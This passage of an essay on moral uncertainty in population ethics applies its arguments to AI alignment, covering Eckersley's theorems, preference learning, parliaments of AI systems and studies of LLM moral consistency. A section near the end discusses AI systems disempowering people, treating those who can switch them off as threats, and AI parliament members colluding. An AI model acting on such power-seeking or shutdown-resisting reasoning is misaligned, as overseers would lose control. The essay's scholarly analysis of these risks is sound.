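If we can't agree which theory is least bad, we might try not to rely on a single one, and there are two different ways to do this. Value pluralists think there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming people, and denied that any formula ranks them. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty and equality are both real values, though more of one may mean less of the other. The second approach starts from moral uncertainty. A morally uncertain person may believe that a single theory is entirely right without knowing which one.

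Pluralism helps with some familiar counterexamples. Someone who values fairness as well as welfare doesn't have to give everything to the utility monster, and Ross's theory lets us weigh truthfulness against a fugitive's life. Pluralism helps much less with the impossibility theorems.

### Holding the other values equal

One of Arrhenius's conditions, which seems undeniable, is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. A pluralist might reject this because the people in the better-off population could all be wicked and not deserve their happiness. Arrhenius replies that we need only compare populations whose members are equally deserving, and likewise for any other value. Then only differences in welfare can make A, A+ or Z better than another, and the three judgments in the Mere Addition Paradox still conflict.

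A pluralist might answer that we can't always hold the other values equal. If great art matters apart from what it adds to anyone's life, a world of muzak and potatoes can't match A in that respect. Parfit similarly suggested to Arrhenius that equality might not make a population better if the good things in its members' lives were of much lower quality. Arrhenius answers that we can imagine the same good things shared out differently. In Z, each person might hear one great concert in a lifetime of muzak. This answers most of the objection, but some people will think a culture is worth more than the same number of concerts scattered among strangers.

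### Leaving populations unranked

Pluralism also makes it easier to believe that some populations are incomparable. There may be no way to weigh one population's greater welfare against another's greater liberty. But this reason doesn't apply when the populations have equal liberty.

Incomparability blocks Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, because the proof moves from "no drab population is better than this excellent one" to "this excellent one is at least as good as any drab population". It doesn't block his 2011 theorem, whose conditions already require certain populations to be at least as good as others. Leaving such a pair unranked violates a condition, just as reversing their ranking would.

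One could avoid the contradiction by replacing "at least as good as" with "not worse than" in the conditions, because "not worse than" need not be transitive. All the weakened conditions hold on a ranking that compares two populations only when everyone in one has the same level of welfare and that level is higher than anyone's in the other. This ranking never ranks a monstrous outcome as better. But it also doesn't imply that it would be better to lift billions of people out of torment at a small loss to one happy person.

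A more sensible partial ranking would compare many more populations, but there would still be some pair that it ranks in the opposite order from what one of the original conditions requires, or leaves unranked. If we may choose either of two unranked populations, we may choose the one that the condition counts as worse.

### Weighting theories by confidence

Suppose instead that one theory is right and we don't know which. If we follow the theory we find most likely, the result depends on whether we count versions of a theory separately. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in egoism. If she divides her confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9 per cent, and egoism becomes the theory she finds most likely.

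*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) explores a method that treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We lock a bicycle even if it probably wouldn't be stolen, because losing it would be much worse than turning a key. Similarly, we can multiply the value each theory gives an option by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results. The sum is the option's expected moral value, and we choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

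This method has a surprising consequence for population ethics. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 100 and we can add one person at 10. On the total view this is an improvement of 10, however many people already exist. On the average view it makes things worse, but by less and less as the population grows. Let us be 99 per cent confident in the average view and 1 per cent confident in the total view, and treat a unit of average welfare as equal in value to a unit of total welfare:

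| People who already exist | Change on the total view | Change on the average view | Change in expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | +10 | -0.9 | -0.79 |
| 999 | +10 | -0.09 | +0.01 |
| 9,999 | +10 | -0.009 | +0.09 |

Once there are about 900 people, we should add the extra person, even though we are almost certain that this makes the world worse. If a unit of average welfare counts for a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 900 million people. Greaves and Ord point out that this is the reverse of compromise views such as Ng's, which resemble the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones.

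In other cases, the stakes on the total view grow without limit. Suppose that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to make imminent extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 future generations at stake, the precaution is worth a tenth of one generation's welfare on the total view, minus the thousandth given up. On a theory that counts only people who already exist, only the sacrifice matters. The net gain on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on the other theory, so even someone just over 1 per cent confident in the total view should take the precaution. Greaves and Ord arrive at a ratio of a hundred million to one for settling 100,000 planets.

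### Comparing one theory's stakes with another's

These calculations assume that we can measure different theories' values on the same scale. Greaves and Ord show how the choice of scale can change the result, using two populations, one of 4 people each with welfare 50 and one of 16 people each with welfare 25. Going from the smaller to the larger raises the total from 200 to 400 and lowers the average from 50 to 25. If we are equally confident in the total and average views, the larger population has the higher expected value, because the gain of 200 outweighs the loss of 25. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million doesn't change how it ranks populations, and it gives the smaller population a much higher expected value.

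Both theories in the extinction example value benefits to people who already exist, so we can fix the scale by assuming that they value these benefits equally and disagree only about future people. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how to compare either theory with the average view. We could also adjust the scales so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on every theory. If we do this separately for each choice between two options, the option backed by more of our confidence always wins, and the total view gets no extra weight when the numbers are large. But what counts as a large stake then depends on which options are available. Some philosophers think that no comparison between theories is meaningful. If they are right, we can't calculate expected moral value at all.

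Even if we can compare the theories, we may not end up following the total view. Someone who is 40 per cent confident in the total view and 10 per cent confident in a view with a critical level of 5 should choose as though she were 50 per cent confident in a view with a critical level of 1. If the rest of her confidence is in the average view and others with limited stakes, she should prefer a large enough population at a welfare of 2 to any population of excellent lives, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion. By the same arithmetic, she should prefer adding ten people in torment to adding a large enough number of people at a welfare of 0.5, which is the Sadistic Conclusion.

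This was to be expected, because if all the theories rank populations by welfare alone, ranking them by expected moral value gives one more complete and transitive ranking, and Arrhenius's theorem applies to it too. The verdicts are perhaps easier to accept as advice to an uncertain person, since she can choose Z while thinking that A is probably better. Greaves and Ord observe that most rival theories count A as only modestly better than a huge Z, while the total view counts Z as vastly better.

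They also ask whether the method is fanatical, and their answer depends on the case. A one-in-a-million suspicion that it is wonderful to set cats on fire surely shouldn't decide what we do. But they think an honest enquirer should probably be at least 1 per cent confident in the total view, which makes the extinction case more like insuring a house. The near-repugnant verdict is harder to defend, because any confidence above zero in the total view produces it if Z is large enough. They accept that someone might reasonably reject the method for such reasons.

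A lot depends on the 1 per cent and on which other theories we consider. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, observes that views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically have unlimited stakes, just as the total view does. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, a vast future with some misery might be terrible, and a little confidence in that view could outweigh the total view. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories with incomparable or circular rankings. Newberry and Ord warn that even slight confidence in a theory that makes many options incomparable might leave every choice without an answer.

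### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different method, which he described as a kind of metaphor. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it, and we do what the parliament would decide.

Newberry and Ord develop the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs matters too but not that of clams, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would choose the pie, though she is 60 per cent confident that eating it is wrong. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. In a parliament of 100 delegates,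 most would strongly oppose the pie, and the ten who represent the view that all animals matter would strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody would object much to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think it would probably win.

To encourage such compromises, they suggest that the delegates bargain and then vote believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This makes even a small party worth winning over. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't.

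Giving each theory seats in proportion to our confidence in it limits the influence of theories with enormous stakes. If we are 1 per cent confident in the total view, it gets one seat in a hundred, whether the choice affects a thousand people or a trillion. Its delegate can still gain influence over a decision about extinction by giving way on other issues, but can't win just because the decision affects so many people.

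Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, to make the bargaining precise. For each theory, we subtract the score if the bargainers fail to agree from an option's score, and raise the difference to the power of our confidence in the theory. We then multiply the results and choose the option with the highest product. Suppose we are equally confident in two theories, and failure to agree scores 0 on both. The first option scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, the second scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. The products are 0, 0 and 0.7, so we choose the compromise. The compromise also has the highest expected moral value, but that result depends on the theories' scales. If we multiply one theory's scores by a million, that theory's favourite option has the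 highest expected value, while the compromise still has the highest product.

The formula works less well when there are only two options and no compromise. If failure to agree counts, for each theory, as the worse of the two options, the solution is a lottery between them. Someone with 1 per cent confidence in the total view and 99 per cent in a view that counts only existing people would then take the precaution against extinction with a probability of 1 per cent. It is also unclear what failure to agree would mean when the theories are all in one person's head, and the answer affects what we should choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their approach is worse than at least one version of expected moral value.

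### Seats, votes and time

The parliament needs a rule about which theories get seats. If any confidence at all earns a seat, the parliament will include delegates for views that hardly anyone should want to bargain with, such as the one about burning cats. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a variant in which each theory receives a share of our resources instead of seats. This suits charitable giving, where a theory with a tenth of our confidence can direct a tenth of the money, but it is less useful to a couple deciding whether to have a child.

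Counting the votes is harder still, because every voting method has some serious defect. Suppose we are equally confident in the total view, the average view and Carlson's view, which puts higher goods first. Each gives a perfectly consistent ranking of the three populations in the Mere Addition Paradox:

| View | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Z | A+ | A |
| Average view | A | Z | A+ |
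| Higher goods first | A+ | A | Z |

If the delegates vote on two populations at a time, A+ beats A by two to one, Z beats A+ by two to one, and A beats Z by two to one. These are the three judgments that caused the paradox. Newberry and Ord call this kind of circle a major theoretical defect. A person who follows her parliament from one vote to the next could end up like the trustee who pays three fees and gets her original plan back.

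Separate votes can also lead to a result that is worse according to every theory. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of seats and three proposals come up in turn. Each proposal is better by 1 according to two of the theories and worse by 3 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. All three proposals pass by two to one, and the combined result is worse by 1 according to every theory. If the delegates had voted on the three proposals as a package, they would have rejected it.

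Newberry and Ord therefore consider a single session that settles all the choices of a lifetime. This would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. They suggest calling a parliament only for decisions that seem to need one, and accept that some inconsistency will remain. Bargains may also fail if our confidence in a theory changes. Its delegates might give way today in return for support next year, but if we read a good argument against the theory in the meantime, they may then have too few seats to hold the others to the bargain.

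## What follows for the values given to AI systems?

An AI system with a mathematical objective ranks every outcome in advance, because the objective gives each one a value, whereas a person can leave many moral questions open until they come up. If every complete ranking of populations has an intolerable implication, the system's objective has one too, however carefully its designers choose it. Eckersley seems to have been the first to draw this conclusion, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), which he first released in 2018. He recommends making the objective uncertain.

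Eckersley's concern extends beyond powerful future systems. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time, risk scores for criminal defendants, autonomous weapons and bureaucracies that follow rigid formulas. Most of their decisions don't change how many people exist, so theorems about populations of different sizes don't apply directly. But a hospital's formula has to weigh minor ailments against deaths, so Norcross's chain of comparisons from a death to a headache is a problem there too. Eckersley expects similar theorems to hold for other competing aims, such as freedom and knowledge, and notes that researchers have already proved some about fairness.

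### How much uncertainty?

Eckersley's results apply to any theorem whose proof shows that its conditions together rank outcomes in a cycle. One of his examples is Arrhenius's version of the Mere Addition Paradox, which has four conditions. We can illustrate it with the paradox's populations A, A+ and Z, plus a population Y, which has the same 10,000 people as Z but with everyone at welfare level 2 instead of 3.

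| Required comparison | Condition behind it |
|---|---|
| A+ is at least as good as A | Dominance Addition: everyone in A gains, and the added lives are worth living |
| Y is at least as good as A+ | Inequality Aversion: a few people at the top lose, and enough people at the bottom gain |
| Z is better than Y | Egalitarian Dominance: both populations are equal, and everyone is better off in Z |
| A is at least as good as Z | Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of barely good ones |

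No transitive ranking can contain all four comparisons. A system with a partial order can leave some pairs undecided, but Eckersley proves that leaving only one undecided is never enough because, as in the simple example with three outcomes, accepting all the other comparisons settles the last one. If the system accepts the top three rows, transitivity implies that Z is better than A, which violates the Quality condition. A system that contradicts none of the four must therefore leave at least two undecided. Two are enough here, because the system can rank A+ above A and Z above Y and compare nothing else.

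This result counts comparisons, and several comparisons may depend on the same condition. The proof of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem uses General Non-Extreme Priority twice, so both gaps could fall under that one condition.

Alternatively, the system could divide its confidence among complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four requirements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/4 or more. For a circle of *n* comparisons, the same reasoning gives 1/*n*, the bound that Eckersley derives by a longer route. A system can keep all four probabilities down to 1/4 by dividing its confidence like this:

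| Ranking, best first | Confidence | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, A+, A | 25% | Quality |
| A, Z, Y, A+ | 25% | Dominance Addition |
| A+, A, Z, Y | 25% | Inequality Aversion |
| Y, A+, A, Z | 25% | Egalitarian Dominance |

But it is hard to see why anyone would want to spread their doubt evenly across the four conditions. Nobody should be 25 per cent confident that making everyone in an equal population better off is no improvement. Someone who is nearly certain of the other three conditions should be nearly certain that Quality is false, as total utilitarians are. That also satisfies Eckersley's theorem, so the theorem gives us no reason to prefer an even spread. The bound hardly matters in a longer circle, since with 1,000 comparisons a system could be 99.9 per cent confident of each one.

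### Acting while undecided

A system that leaves a comparison undecided still fails to satisfy the condition that requires the comparison, and it still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the undecided options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal.

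An AI system that treats unranked options as equally good can make everyone worse off. Suppose its partial order ranks only A+ above A and Z above Y, so A+ is not ranked against Z or Y. The system may then switch from Z to A+, and later from A+ to Y. This leaves the same 10,000 people with a welfare of 2 each instead of 3, although the system ranks Y below Z. Doing nothing is safe only if inaction is harmless, which it isn't when two patients need a hospital's only bed.

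Eckersley suggests that a system using probabilities should take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Given the confidence levels in the table above, each of the four populations has a 25 per cent chance of being best, so it would be sensible for the system to ask. But if the options come up two at a time, it is 75 per cent confident that A+ is better than A, Y better than A+, Z better than Y, and A better than Z. If the required margin is less than 50 points, the system will switch from A to A+ to Y to Z and back to A, like the trustee who kept paying to change her plan.

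He also considers choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. This would stop the system from always sacrificing the same value, but two patients in the same condition might get different treatment for no reason anyone could give them.

### Would an uncertain system share power?

Many researchers worry that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would have a reason to disempower people, because they might get in its way. Eckersley thinks moral uncertainty would help. He conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, but points out that totalitarian politics has often rested on claims of moral certainty.

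The comparison is suggestive, but uncertainty can also be a reason to seek power. Suppose a system doesn't know whether to maximise total or average welfare. Control over the economy would help with either goal, and would let the system put off choosing until it had worked out which was right. The conjecture's exception is also very wide, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

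An AI system has a better reason to leave people in charge if it is uncertain about what is good and thinks people can help it find out. The kind of uncertainty therefore seems to matter more than the amount. A partial order, which leaves some values unranked against each other, doesn't obviously provide the right kind. A system that treats two values as impossible to compare has no reason to expect people to know how to compare them.

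### Learning values from people

Engineers can train a system without choosing a moral theory or writing down a moral objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human supervisors compare two of a system's responses or actions, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Eckersley argues that the conflict in the theorems is still present in the supervisors' choices, and that it will persist if the system turns those choices into a complete ranking.

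Suppose the supervisors all give the required answer to each of the four comparisons above. No set of scores for A, A+, Y and Z can agree with all four answers. The usual statistical method assumes that the bigger the gap between two options' scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher-scoring one. If the supervisors see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all four populations the same score, as it would if they had answered at random. If they see one pair less often than the other three, the best fit reverses their answer to that pair. So which conviction the system gives up may depend on how often its engineers happened to ask about each one.

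In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) separate three tasks: weighing different values in a single case, allowing for uncertainty about the facts and about morality, and combining different people's views. They argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see, though many researchers hope it will spare them from weighing the values themselves. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them.

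Their example is software that decides whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical record. Leaving it up preserves the record and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect children. If an option needs two points in its favour, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Asking users what they think of the photograph won't tell the designers which rule to adopt.

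Combining everyone's views is sometimes a mistake. Baum and Slavkovik think a majority shouldn't be able to overrule someone who believes nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block nude pictures. This seems right for a phone, but it doesn't help with decisions that affect everybody, such as a government's choice of energy policy.

### A parliament of AI systems

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a moral parliament whose members are real AI systems, unlike Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates. Dale and Saad worry about systems capable enough to change their values in response to a philosophical argument. Their main example is the argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, so we have no reason to trust them. A system that accepted this argument might abandon the values its designers gave it.

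If the members have very different outlooks, the same argument is unlikely to mislead them all. The parliament acts only when enough members agree, so most of its mistakes should be failures to act, which people can correct later. Dale and Saad suggest a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4: a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of commonsense morality. The researchers would give them fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad has nothing to do with moral facts. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person (in fact hypothetical) in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

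Requiring agreement prevents the circles that majority voting can produce, but it also blocks many changes. Suppose one member holds the total view, another the average view, and a third puts higher goods first. They will never all agree to replace A, A+ or Z with one of the others, so the parliament will keep whichever it starts with. Dale and Saad accept that their approach loses much of its appeal where waiting is dangerous, as in combat or on a motorway.

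They also worry that the members might collude. Newberry and Ord could stipulate how their delegates would behave, but nobody can do that with real AI systems.

### Do language models judge consistently?

Today's language models have no written ranking of outcomes that we could inspect, so researchers have to test how they answer. The simplest test is to reword a dilemma and see whether the verdict changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Ten pairs is a small sample, but *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result from testing four models on 262 prompts and paraphrases of them. In one prompt, the models had to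 choose whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first, though individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Madur also asked the models which ethical theory they were applying. Turning on reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of 100 scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the named theory in 9 to 19 per cent. This suggests that the models weren't deriving their verdicts from the theories they named.

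Changing who tells the story affects a language model's moral verdict more than changing the wording does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by four older models. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a more alarming figure, with contradictions in up to 78 per cent of paired responses. That is seven pairs out of nine, from three small models answering questions about a single scenario, whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia. The questions also differed in more than wording, since one emphasised the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect her from harm. A thoughtful person might well have stressed different things in reply.

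A model could pass every rewording test and still consistently prefer A+ to A, Y to A+, Z to Y, and A to Z. Finding such circles takes a different experiment. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which makes 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six groups of descriptions and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer.

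| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The likelier answers fit a single ranking | 36 |
| They fit a single ranking, and each has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of complete rankings | 13 |

If we tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs, the answers would fit a single ranking about once in 400 sets. So 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, though well short of what we would want from a system that makes important decisions. The last row comes close to testing Eckersley's proposal that a system should divide its confidence among complete rankings, and most of the sets failed that test.

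Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may be small, since exchanging two neighbours in a list of seven counts as a change. But in one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations before the swap and the second least bad after it, or the reverse. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, but for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that do.

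Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic literature, rewarding it for good arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

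### The case for one explicit theory

If learned values can depend on the order of two sentences, giving a system one explicit theory is appealing, because its designers could then work out many of its mistakes in advance. Philosophers have spent forty years finding the total view's worst implications, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model. A hospital that used a formula for counting healthy years of life could run it on thousands of imaginary patients, publish the results and invite objections. It would also treat patients in the same condition alike. Baum and Slavkovik also want people to be able to trace a system's decisions to explicit justifications and challenge them, though they don't recommend a single theory. Wasson and colleagues suggest that one consistently applied ranking may be the right goal in high-stakes settings that follow a protocol.

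Neither the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 nor OpenAI's Model Spec commits models to a single moral theory.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the disputed conclusions into an AI system while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about them. But people also disagree about how likely each theory is to be true, so choosing probabilities for an uncertain objective is just as controversial. A better reason for caution is that a mistake in an explicit theory is repeated whenever the same case comes up. For example, a formula that undervalues one group of patients will do so in every hospital that uses it.

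Knowing about a mistake in advance helps only if somebody prevents it. Designers could prevent it by making the system refer certain cases to people, such as decisions that affect who will exist. The system would then have an explicit theory that leaves some questions unanswered, much like the partial order Eckersley recommends. This could work well in a hospital, where such cases are fairly rare and doctors are available to decide them. It would work less well for a system that ran an economy, because almost everything it did would affect who was born.
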